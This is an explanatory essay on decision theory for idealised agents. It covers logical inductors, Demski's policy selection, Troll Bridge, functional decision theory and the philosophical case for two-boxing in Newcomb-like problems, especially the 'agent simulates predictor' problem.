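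## Choosing a policy at an early stage of reasoning, 2016–2017

Mennen's agent needed a source of probabilities for mathematical statements, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one the same year. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises it as more statements are proved. With such an algorithm, an agent in ASP can estimate its predictor's forecast without having to prove it, and its estimates improve the longer it thinks. By the end of 2017, this had led to a proposal that the agent should choose its policy early, while its estimates are still rough, and do the rest of its thinking afterwards.

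### Prices for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory deals badly with facts that one could work out but hasn't. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%.

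Logical inductors give answers of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n is the inductor's probability for the statement at that stage, written P_n. A slow program lists theorems, and traders try to profit from prices that fit badly with the theorems or with each other. Suppose the inductor priced "this program returns 0" and "this program returns 1" at $1 each. A trader could sell one share of each for $2 in total and would owe at most $1. If the inductor kept pricing statements at 30 cents and 80% of them turned out true, a trader who bought them all would make an average of 50 cents a share.

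A sequence of prices counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. The traders include every strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time grows at a manageable rate as the days go by. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this condition and prove that any such prices approach a consistent set of beliefs in the long run. The prices also reflect patterns in mathematics well before the list of theorems confirms them, and they are set as if the inductor's later prices will be more reliable than its present ones. As *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* points out, the prices are useful even for statements that nobody ever proves or refutes.

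The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also doesn't make decisions, so anyone who wants an agent has to add a rule for choosing.

### The agent that uses its final probabilities

The simplest rule is to run the inductor for as long as time allows and then apply EDT to its prices. The agent faces a long series of problems, and in problem n it runs the inductor to stage n. It then uses the prices at that stage to calculate E_n(U(n) | A(n) = a), the expected payoff if it does a, for each act a, and does the act with the highest expected payoff.

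In ASP this agent two-boxes. Suppose the predictor assigns probability q to one-boxing and puts $1,000,000 × q in the opaque box. The agent has more time than the predictor, so by stage n its prices have settled on the true value of q, whichever act it considers. Two-boxing therefore looks $1,000 better, and the agent chooses it in problem after problem. The predictor learns to expect this, so q falls towards 0 and the agent ends up with about $1,000 each time.

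By May 2017 Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, had described two wider difficulties for agents of this kind in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. One is similar to the spurious proof problem, but with probabilities, and concerns acts that the agent never takes. Suppose the agent can choose to receive either 5 or 10. With some logical inductors, it will choose 5 for ever. A single trader that starts with most of the money can keep the expected payoff of choosing 10 close to zero by making bets that apply only if the agent chooses 10. The agent then chooses 5, which voids the bets, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next problem.

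An obvious remedy is exploration, in which the agent picks a small number ε and does any act that the inductor gives a probability below ε. This resembles Nesov's diagonal step, because the agent does what it has calculated to be too unlikely. The inductor therefore can't predict when the agent will explore. The agent gathers real evidence about both acts and chooses 10 in all but a small fraction of cases.

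But exploration only shows what happens when the agent does something unexpected. Garrabrant gave an example that resembles Newcomb's problem. The agent again receives the number it chooses, plus 100 times the probability that the inductor gave to its choosing 5. Let ε be 1%, and suppose the agent usually chooses 5, so that this probability is 99%. It normally gets 5 + 99 = 104. When it explores and chooses 10, it gets 10 + 99 = 109. So it learns that 10 is better and starts choosing 10, and the probability falls to 1%. It now normally gets 10 + 1 = 11, and when it explores and chooses 5, it gets 5 + 1 = 6. Choosing 10 still looks better, so the agent keeps doing it and normally gets 11, although it would normally get 104 if it kept choosing 5.

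In this example, the agent loses even though it has no advantage in computing power over the predictor, which has exactly the same beliefs. Exploration misleads the agent in the same way in ASP. The predictor can't foresee the rare exploratory rounds, so it puts the same amount in the box whichever act the agent tries, and two-boxing always earns $1,000 more.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts that the agent has already calculated. He removed the trouble with exploration by making the predictor much more powerful than the agent. But only the agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent again chooses 5 or 10 and receives that number. If b is 1, it also receives 100 times the probability that the predictor gives to its choosing 5 if b were 0. The best policy is to choose 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1, which yields 5 or 110, an average of 57.5. The agent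 instead always chooses 10 and averages 10, because when b is 0, it has no reason to care what the predictor expects, and when b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0.

People face this problem when they keep secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have something to hide. Garrabrant noted that poker involves many such choices.

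A UDT agent with ordinary probabilities could handle the bit b by going back to the probabilities it had before learning it. A logical inductor has no such starting point, since its later prices don't come from conditioning its first ones on new evidence. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an effort to supply one. The resulting agent could set aside what it had learned about which mathematical axioms hold, but not the results of its own computations, which the problem requires it to set aside.

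### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), proposed in late 2016, gets the million in a different way, by changing what the agent imagines when it considers an act. The agent treats its decision problem as a function, called an embedder, that takes any strategy as input. The embedder for ASP uses the strategy in both the choice of boxes and the predictor's calculation. It returns $1,000,000 for "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box", so the agent copies the first strategy and one-boxes.

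The agent also has to find out which embedder describes its situation. It starts with a finite list and applies what its designers called a reality filter. An embedder passes if, with the agent's own program in the slot, it gives the payoff that the agent actually receives. The agent then picks the passing embedder that offers the highest payoff.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) argued that this optimism could lead to a crash in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose both use ADT. One embedder on their list assumes that the other driver sees whichever strategy goes into the slot and adapts to it, so if "never swerve" goes in, the other driver swerves. Both drivers adopt this embedder because it is the most attractive on the list, and they crash. The essay raised the suspicion that ADT solves ASP for the same reason. The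 agent assumes that it will get the rewards of any strategy it copies. If it calculated more realistically, it would notice that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in the case at hand, take both boxes, and lose the million.

The argument about chicken contained a mistake. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) pointed out that the imagined opponent in the attractive embedder chooses from one embedder, while the real opponent chooses from the whole list. If two drivers kept crashing, this embedder would keep wrongly predicting that the opponent would swerve. It would then fail the reality filter, and the remaining embedders recommend swerving.

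The same write-up describes other faults that could not be explained away. The original paper on ADT claimed to prove that the agent does at least as well as every strategy it can copy, but a game with two boxes is a counterexample. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box it expects the agent not to take, and one of the boxes is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10 to the agent. The agent alternates unpredictably between the boxes and averages about $5. Against the same predictions, always taking the shiny box or always taking the plain one would have earned about $500 on average. Switching to one of these strategies would not earn the agent $500, because the predictor tracks the agent and not the strategies it copies.

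ADT also needs its list of embedders to be finite. With an infinite list, an optimistic agent would always have a reason to press a button that gives electric shocks, because for every number k there is an embedder on which the shocks stop after k presses and rewards follow for ever. The theory treats each choice separately, so it has no account of plans, and an agent using it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The write-up includes a weaker guarantee as a conjecture, but attempts to prove and disprove it both failed.

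### Demski's algorithm

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, December 2017) keeps the inductor but changes when the agent decides. The agent runs the inductor to an early stage and uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor to a much later stage, and the policy determines how it acts on the later prices. As in UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a map from information to acts, but here the information is the result of its own further thinking.

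In symbols, with m = f(n):

best(n) = the policy p in Π(n) with the highest E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p)

policy(n) = a random member of Π(n) in exploration rounds, otherwise best(n)

A(n) = the act that policy(n) gives for P_n

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of the problem and also the late stage, the furthest the agent runs its inductor.
- f(n) is the early stage, which must be far smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log n.
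- P_n is the full list of prices at stage n, and E_m is an expected value calculated from the prices at stage m.
- Π(n) is the set of policies the agent considers. Each is a program that takes P_n and returns an act.
- U(x) is the payoff in problem x.

The formula contains x as well as n because the early prices may not yet cover statements about a number as large as n. The agent therefore estimates a policy's average performance over all the problems that share the early stage m. If f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, then every problem from number 1,048,576 to number 2,097,151 uses stage 20. Grouping these problems loses little, since the policy can look at the true n when it runs. Demski also assumes an inductor that withstands traders with exponential time instead of polynomial time. Writing n takes about log n digits, and under this assumption prices at stage log n are reliable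 for statements of that length.

The set of candidate policies, Π(n), has to grow, or it might never include the best policy, but it must not grow too fast. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, and with thousands of poorly understood candidates, the highest estimate will usually be much too high. If the set grows slowly enough, a trader can detect that the top candidates are overpriced and bet against them, which lowers their estimates.

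The most important detail is how the agent explores. Demski had worked this out in October, in *Predictable Exploration*. An agent that wants the million has to learn what happens when others expect it to one-box, so it should explore in a way that others can foresee. But if it can foresee its own exploration, it knows which act it will take and has no basis for estimating the results of the others. Using two stages removes the conflict. The agent explores in a way that can't be predicted from the prices at stage f(n), the only prices it uses to compare policies, but anyone who runs an inductor for longer can work out when the agent will explore and which policy it will try.

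### The million recovered

Demski's version of ASP is simpler than the proof-based models in one respect. In those models, the agent had more computing power and the predictor had stronger axioms. With inductors, the two differ only in the stage they can reach, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. The agent can run its inductor to stage n, but the predictor can only reach an earlier stage, g(n). The predictor fills the opaque box according to the probability that its prices assign to one-boxing.

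Suppose f(n) is small enough that the predictor can retrace the whole process by which the agent chooses its policy. The steps are then:

1. At stage f(n), the prices don't yet settle what the predictor will forecast. They do reflect the fact that the forecast follows the agent's policy, and exploratory rounds have confirmed it.
2. The policy "one-box whatever the later prices are" therefore has an expected payoff of about $1,000,000. "Two-box whatever the later prices are" is worth about $1,000. So is the policy of waiting for P_n and then taking the act with the best expected payoff, because that leads to two-boxing.
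3. The agent chooses the first of these policies, the predictor works out that it has done so, and the box is full.
4. The agent runs its inductor to stage n and can now see exactly what the predictor did. Its policy prescribes one-boxing all the same.

So the agent simulates the predictor and still gets the million, because it compares policies before it knows the prediction and can't revise its choice based on what it learns later.

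The result depends on the predictor having enough time to work out which policy the agent chooses. If g(n) is no larger than f(n), the early prices may already reveal the forecast. "Two-box whatever happens" then looks $1,000 better, as it did to the agent that used its final probabilities. For any f, some predictor is weak enough to make the agent lose.

The best policy also depends on how the predictor turns a probability into money. If it fills the box whenever it puts the chance of one-boxing at 95% or more, the agent does best to one-box just over 95% of the time. The box is always full, and in nearly 5% of cases the agent takes the other $1,000 as well, for an average of about $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $1,000,050. This requires a source of randomness that the predictor can't see through. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 × p, where p is its probability for one-boxing, an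 agent that one-boxes with probability p averages

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p.

That is highest when p is 1, so the agent one-boxes every time. Holding back 5% would cut its average to $950,050.

A proof-based agent can't easily copy the method. In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considered an agent that reasons in PA against a predictor whose axioms also include the consistency of PA, much as in Slepnev's model. If the agent always stopped early and acted, it could prove that one-boxing has a short proof which the predictor will find, and it would one-box. But an agent that always stops early wastes its computing power on problems where longer reasoning helps. To stop early only when it should, the agent would need to reach a point that is early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does if it acts then, but late enough for the agent to have checked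 that the predictor's short proofs lead to no false results. Without that check, it can't rule out getting the money from both boxes. Demski thought it very unlikely that any such point exists, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. An inductor can learn from experience to trust the predictor's proofs without checking them, so it probably does have a suitable interval.

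Drescher had left open what it means to suppose that a program returns something other than what it does return, and the two stages help clarify this. Someone analyzing ASP from outside can swap one agent for another and see how the payoff changes, but for an agent inside the problem there is only one agent and one payoff. Demski's answer is that the agent can recover something like the outside view by going back to a stage at which it had not yet worked out the facts. At that stage, the dependence of the forecast on the policy is an ordinary conditional expectation. Each level of computing power gives its own view of what depends on what, and some of these views come close to what people have in mind, but Demski did not claim that any one of them is the correct one.

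### A coin that the agent can compute

Counterfactual mugging shows most clearly what the choice of f involves. Suppose that Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of π instead of the coin toss in the original version. It asks for the $100 if the digit is even, and pays the $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid in the even case. An agent that has computed the digit and found it even sees paying only as a loss of $100.

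At an early enough stage, the prices give each parity a probability of one half, so the policy of paying has the higher expected payoff, as it does with a tossed coin. The agent chooses to pay, later computes that the digit is even, and hands over the money. Paying is still the better policy if the early prices favor an even digit, as long as they put its probability below 10,000/10,100, or about 99%.

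If the digit is so easy to compute that the inductor has settled its parity by stage f(n), the agent refuses to pay. With a slower-growing f, the agent pays on more coins but takes longer to start making reasonable choices. If an inductor's prices are too crude for choosing good policies until stage 1,000, an agent with f(n) = √n starts choosing well at problem number 1,000,000. With f(n) = log₂ n, it starts at problem number 2^1000, which has 302 digits. Until then, it commits to policies based on prices that may be absurd. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off, not a defect of his algorithm. To pay on easier coins, an agent must act as if it didn't know things that are quite easy to find out, so it has to take more outlandish possibilities seriously.

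Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings and cases of ASP at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the first prices are too poor to recognise such cases, let alone to deal with them. Armstrong also suggested that the agent could commit itself to ignoring the result of the coin. Demski accepted this as a special case of choosing a policy, since a policy can respond to information in any way, but he doubted that all information can be sorted into what to use and what to ignore.

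An agent that selects its policy early also does well on several other problems, for the same reason. It takes the 10 and leaves the 5, because it explores both. It refuses to pay the researcher who sends a letter about the scandal, because the early prices give the scandal the same probability under either policy. Demski's gardening example is less clear-cut. Someone builds an agent and switches it on only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. Planting is a nuisance to the agent, but it would rather plant flowers than never exist. This has the form of ASP, with existence in place of the million, and the agent plants the flowers if it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists. But it may well have sensory data or axioms about itself from the first stage, in which case no stage is early enough.

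The results are uncertain when there is more than one agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, Demski thought agents might settle near a policy of cooperating slightly more often than they expect the other to cooperate. This isn't an equilibrium, since the other player gains by cooperating slightly less. In 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he concluded that UDT offers no tools for coordination between agents. The disadvantage of deciding early when other agents also do so became a separate topic.

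### Troll Bridge

Demski's post also describes a problem that early selection does not solve. The underlying results are Sam Eisenstat's, and a later essay, *Troll Bridge*, gives a fuller account. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as exploration. In the policy-selection version, the agent gets 5 for staying put, 10 for crossing, and 0 for crossing in an exploration round. An agent that crossed because it thought crossing was best would always get 10.

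An agent whose first prices happened to favour staying would cross only when exploring, the bridge would blow up each time, and the agent would never correct its mistake. Eisenstat's argument shows that an agent whose prices favour crossing will also end up refusing. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 0", and take n large enough for the early prices to be consistent with what has been proved by then.

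1. Suppose that a proof of S is available at stage f(n).
2. The early prices then value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the best policy is to stay.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is 0.
4. So if S has a proof by stage f(n), S is true.
5. The proof system can go through steps 1 to 4 itself. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves S.
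6. The agent finds this proof and stays put in every round except when it explores.

As with a spurious proof, the conclusion is vacuously true in ordinary rounds, because the agent never crosses. In exploration rounds, the payoff for crossing really is 0. This result is more troubling because exploration and the diagonal step were supposed to prevent spurious reasoning. In Troll Bridge they make it possible, since step 3 works only because the agent sometimes crosses for a reason other than its own advantage. The essay concludes that simply dropping these devices would not solve the problem, because ordinary spurious proofs would return.

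The size of the loss makes no difference. The essay considers an agent whose probabilities agree with everything provable, and which would lose a millionth of a unit if the bridge blew up and gain 10 if it held. The agent still refuses to cross, because it has become certain that crossing leads to the explosion, so the possible gain carries no weight. An agent with a logical inductor may cross safely and collect its reward for a very long time, then stop for good once the proof is found.

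Choosing a smaller f only delays the point at which the agent gives up crossing the bridge. A single argument about the bridge covers every sufficiently large n, and any f that keeps growing will eventually reach a stage at which the proof is available. With f(n) = log₂ n and a proof that appears at stage 1,000, the agent gives up crossing at problem number 2^1000 instead of number 1,000. A smaller f does help in counterfactual mugging, because Omega can keep using harder digits as n increases, so the early stage still comes before the result of the coin. In the bridge problem, only an f that stopped growing could avoid the proof permanently, and the agent would then have to choose its policies with prices that never improved.

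Demski admitted that he had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering an inductor in which a trader determined to cross starts with 90% of the money. Demski expected this trader to go bankrupt once the list of theorems included the proof, at least if the inductor's prices jump to $1 as soon as a statement is proved. He agreed that it needed checking.

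Others questioned whether the agent is making a mistake at all. A reader of *Troll Bridge* retold the argument for an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good. Such a proof would amount to a proof of its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can give, so the agent is right not to cross. Demski accepted that a purely proof-based agent has some excuse, because it can't weigh risks, but he objected to how it reasons about the act. A chess player should judge a move by what follows from it on the board. If she reasons instead that only a lunatic would play the move, and infers that the rest of her game would go badly, she may reject a good move merely because she had not been going to play it. Mennen's agent had the same problem when it took its own act as a sign that the predictor's axioms were inconsistent. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski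 still called the problem "real and concerning", though he thought there were ways to avoid it. One was to distinguish what an agent expects if it acts from what would happen if it did, while requiring the two to agree.

### How early is early enough?

Demski called his algorithm "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", although he knew of no other trick that solved so many problems at once. When Christiano asked what it added to UDT2, an informal successor to UDT, Demski named no problem that UDT2 would get wrong. The advantage was that one could define policy selection precisely and use f to set how much the agent ignores.

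His main complaint was that the theory gives no way to choose f. The agent should select its policy after the prices have become sensible but before it learns facts that it would do better not to act on, and both times vary from problem to problem. In ASP, the right f depends on the predictor's own limit, g, but the agent must have f before it knows which predictor it will meet.

Demski was also unsure whether the agent would keep using its method. Once the early stage has picked a policy, the agent can't change it. A good policy might use the later prices to work out what a better policy would do and then do that, but the early stage isn't guaranteed to pick such a policy. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without undermining its earlier choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines more generally when agents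 keep their way of deciding over time, and sketches some positive results for several versions of UDT.

Years after the original post, Richard Ngo proposed choosing f less arbitrarily by running the agent's inductor to an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), and letting those prices determine how to use the prices at stage f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but they also lead to more foolish decisions by the earliest level, which ultimately controls the rest. He thought no general solution was possible, because an agent can identify the facts it should not act on only if it has already thought about them or happens to start with the right beliefs. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. The agent may miss chances to cooperate if it sets aside too little, but may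 hand control to beings that people don't believe exist if it sets aside too much.

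## Whether the losing agent is irrational

Most writers who tried to repair the agent in ASP assumed that it was making a mistake, but many philosophers would disagree. Once the agent knows that the opaque box is empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing, so it is hard to see why taking both is irrational. Philosophers have defended two-boxing this way since the 1970s. The dispute sharpened in 2017, when two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a theory to replace both CDT and EDT.

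### The case for taking both boxes

Defenders of CDT concede that two-boxers tend to end up poorer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if a predictor rewards people for irrational choices it foresees, irrational people will get rich, but that doesn't make them rational. David Lewis gave much the same answer in 1981. James Joyce later added that a two-boxer may well envy the one-boxer, who got to choose with a million dollars in the box, but that wishing for better options is no reason to choose a worse one from those she has.

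Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* discusses at length a case of Derek Parfit's that shows how being irrational can benefit someone. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The police are 15 minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could report his license plate number. So the man swallows a drug that makes him crazy for a while. Threats no longer work on him, and he is unlikely to record the number, so the robber has little reason to do anything but flee.

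Parfit concluded that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but that what he did under the drug was still irrational. A defender of CDT can say the same about ASP. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent would do well to replace its way of deciding with a simple rule that one-boxes. If it later followed that rule when the box was empty, it would still be giving up $1,000.

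The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the losing agent in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), written after he refereed a paper on that theory for a journal. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and no future blackmailer will learn from this case. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. A policy of refusing might have kept the blackmailer away, but the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

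Schwarz also questions whether two-boxers really do worse. With transparent boxes, someone gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether they see a million dollars or an empty box. By this measure, the agent in ASP does better than a one-boxer who has calculated that the box is empty. One-boxers do better only if we compare agents who find different amounts in the box. Schwarz thinks that comparison answers a different question, about what an engineer should build. He thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well its followers do in a wide range of problems, no matter how they came to face them.

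Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* describes a tournament that shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In it, 99 agents that use logical decision theories (UDT and its relatives) and one that uses CDT play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent plays every other once, without knowing which kind it faces, and the payoffs are those of the earlier example: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. The 99 cooperate and average 98 × 2 / 99, or about 1.98 a game. The CDT agent defects and gets 3 every time. It scores highest in the tournament, but if all 100 agents used CDT, each would average only 1.

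### Dispositions that pay

The opposing tradition began well before UDT. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier contrasted two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser picks whatever act is best for her at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. Parfit's robbery case challenges the second claim.

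Gauthier's argument depends on how well people can read one another. He assumed that they are "translucent", which means that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Suppose half the population is constrained, and use the same payoffs as in the tournament. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into cooperating. In all other cases both defect and get 1. Then:

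- a constrained maximiser averages 1 + (p − q)/2;
- a straightforward maximiser averages 1 + q.

Constraint is advantageous when p is more than three times q. If nobody can recognise a constrained maximiser, p is 0 and her disposition does not benefit her. A one-boxer in ASP is in the same position if its reasoning is too complicated for the predictor to follow.

Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice concerns plans instead of dispositions. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out, even if another act later looks better taken by itself. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it would abandon that plan, so it settles for a worse one that it will keep to. In Parfit's desert, the resolute traveller pays the driver, while the sophisticated traveller knows that he won't pay and looks for some way to bind himself.

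A resolute agent in ASP would plan to one-box, simulate the predictor and then one-box as planned. Demski's policy-selecting agent does the same, but only because its later reasoning cannot change the policy. A resolute agent could change its mind but sees a reason not to. It still has to adopt the plan before it learns the forecast, so it also needs an answer to Demski's question about how early to decide.

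### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rule that would make such resolutions unnecessary. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. When it compares outputs, it assumes that anything else that computes the same function, or accurately models it, would change along with its own act.

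Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither affects the other. If the sum were different, both displays would be different. They call this link subjunctive dependence. It includes causal dependence but excludes mere correlation, such as both calculators happening to be pink, since painting one green would not change the other's color.

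Let V be the payoff, x what the agent has observed, P its probabilities and G a graph of what depends on what. CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act. FDT intervenes instead on the output of the agent's decision function for the input it has received:

choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

When an FDT agent imagines giving a different output, it also imagines the predictor's forecast changing with it. Like a UDT agent, it does not use its observation x to rule out worlds. In the version its developers prefer, FDT chooses a whole policy, as UDT 1.1 does.

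An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. It also pets the kitten in the parasite example, because the parasite does not model anyone's decisions. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a test to show that such cases differ, which asks whether a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to act a certain way. The agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. In a world where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, the agent would refuse to commit to giving up smoking, because quitting does nothing about the lesion.

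Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent and full. They think an agent should act as it would have committed to act, and CDT and EDT agents would commit to one-boxing in advance if they could. They also argue that a rational agent should never expect information to harm it, as an EDT agent does when it would pay for a blindfold. Their main argument is that FDT agents end up richer.

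Barnett has a counterexample to the first of these arguments. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the customer, but anyone who registered last year gets $100 off. The best plan is to register and then join, which gains the customer $50. A customer who can't remember whether they registered, and thinks the probability that they did is p, expects to gain 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars by joining, and so should join only if p is at least one half. Acting as if they had registered doesn't get them the discount. In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor responds to the agent's way of choosing, so it can reward a one-boxer who never made a commitment.

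To apply FDT to ASP, we need to know whether the graph G has an arrow from the agent's decision function to the forecast. If it does, setting the function's output to "one-box" also changes the forecast and fills the box. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The "do" operation recalculates the forecast even though the agent has already calculated it. But if we treat the forecast as the output of a separate program that the agent has run, there is no arrow. The box stays empty whichever output the agent imagines, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

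Yudkowsky and Soares would have some reason to draw the arrow. They hold that a prediction must match the act it predicts as long as the predictor makes no errors, just as two calculators of different designs must agree. But they have no general method for finding such arrows. They would like an operation for working out what else would change if any given mathematical statement were true, but they say they don't know how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent already has the right graph and describe constructing it as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

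The correct graph is especially unclear in ASP. In Slepnev's version, the predictor has found a proof that the agent two-boxes. Suppose the agent's function returned "one-box" instead. We might imagine that the predictor would then have found a different proof and filled the box. Or we might keep the actual proof, since the agent can check every step of it, and imagine that its conclusion is false, in which case the box would be empty. Either way, some part of mathematics has to change, and FDT has no rule for deciding which part.

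The claim that information never harms an FDT agent also depends on whether the arrow disappears once the agent has calculated the forecast. If it does, the agent will two-box after running the simulation, so it would do better to pay beforehand to avoid running it, as an EDT agent would.

Schwarz doubts that we can make sense of impossible suppositions like these. Mathematicians who suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime number, accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT agents reasoned this way, supposing a false output would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million dollars and that it contained a round square. Barnett makes a similar objection, and the spurious proofs of 2012 were examples of the problem in working programs.

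Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an open conjecture were true or if it were false, even though one of the two is presumably impossible. But this depends on the mathematicians not knowing the answer. The agent in ASP has already computed the forecast, so it can't reason about the alternative as an open question.

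### Philosophers' policy theories

Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by supposing instead, "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes here." This could have been true, since such agents are possible. Some philosophers have developed theories along these lines, and Barnett compares two of them with his own.

Wolfgang Spohn (2012) keeps causal reasoning but adds the agent's decision to the causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision situation is a common cause of its act and the prediction. Spohn simplifies the graph by removing the decision and drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow only summarizes the effect of the common cause, since Spohn doesn't believe in backward causation. An agent that uses the simplified graph one-boxes. Barnett finds it unclear what Spohn's agent would do if it learned something relevant before acting,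 as the agent in ASP does. If it holds the computed forecast fixed, it two-boxes despite the arrow.

Christopher Meacham (2010) thinks a theory has a defect if agents who follow it would have bound themselves to act differently. His agent chooses a strategy that covers every decision problem it might face, and it evaluates strategies using the probabilities it ought to have had before receiving any evidence. This sets aside facts the agent has observed, such as that a transparent box is full. Facts it has calculated are harder to set aside, because perfectly consistent probabilities make every mathematical truth certain from the start. Meacham's agent therefore one-boxes in ASP only if the forecast depends on something the agent could still be uncertain about, such as which agent the predictor studied.

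Barnett calls his own theory policy-based causal decision theory. Where a CDT agent imagines intervening on its act, Barnett's agent imagines intervening on its policy. It chooses the act a with the highest value of

the sum over o of P(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) · U(o),

where o is an outcome and π_a means "be the kind of agent that does a in this problem". The policy is a physical thing, the earliest object that fully contains the agent's way of deciding. For a computer program, this is normally its original source code. When the agent compares policies, it ignores whatever it has observed since that code came into existence, so it pays in counterfactual mugging.

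This theory explains one-boxing in ASP simply. If the predictor studied the agent's code, the code is an ordinary cause of the forecast, and different code would have caused a different forecast. The agent doesn't have to imagine a fixed program returning a different output from its actual one. If the agent ignores the forecast it has calculated, as it ignores its observations, it finds that one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and chooses it.

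But the result depends on how the predictor learned about the agent. In one of Barnett's examples, a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a machine that runs it, so the writing is a common cause of what both machines do. In another, the professor only asks each student to build a machine that uses their favourite decision theory, and they independently choose the same algorithm. Each machine then has its own policy, and changing one has no effect on the other. Similarly, an agent using Barnett's theory would two-box in ASP if the predictor had analysed an identical program that had no causal connection to the agent's code. An FDT agent would treat the two cases the same.

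Barnett's policies also contain too little information for ASP, because π_a specifies only what the agent does. "Be the kind of agent that one-boxes" describes both a program that immediately returns 1 and a program that returns 1 after too much reasoning for the predictor to follow. The predictor fills the box for the first but may leave it empty for the second, so the agent can't calculate the value of π_a without knowing how it would reach its decision. Barnett assumes agents with unlimited computing resources, for whom this would rarely matter.

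### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory does best in every problem, because someone can always offer a prize to people who use a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems. They define these informally as problems in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand.

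Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* has an older term for the second condition. It calls a problem decision-determined if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches that decision, so two agents that would make the same choices must get the same payoff. Ordinary Newcomb meets this condition as long as the predictor is equally good at predicting everyone. The transparent version meets it too, provided we count what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

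In ASP, the payoff depends on more than which act the agent chooses. The two programs just described both one-box, but one gets $1,000,000 and the other may get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that in Newcomb's problem it doesn't matter how or why someone one-boxes, "so long as you one-box predictably". A powerful predictor can predict every one-boxer, but a weak one can predict only those that decide in a particular way.

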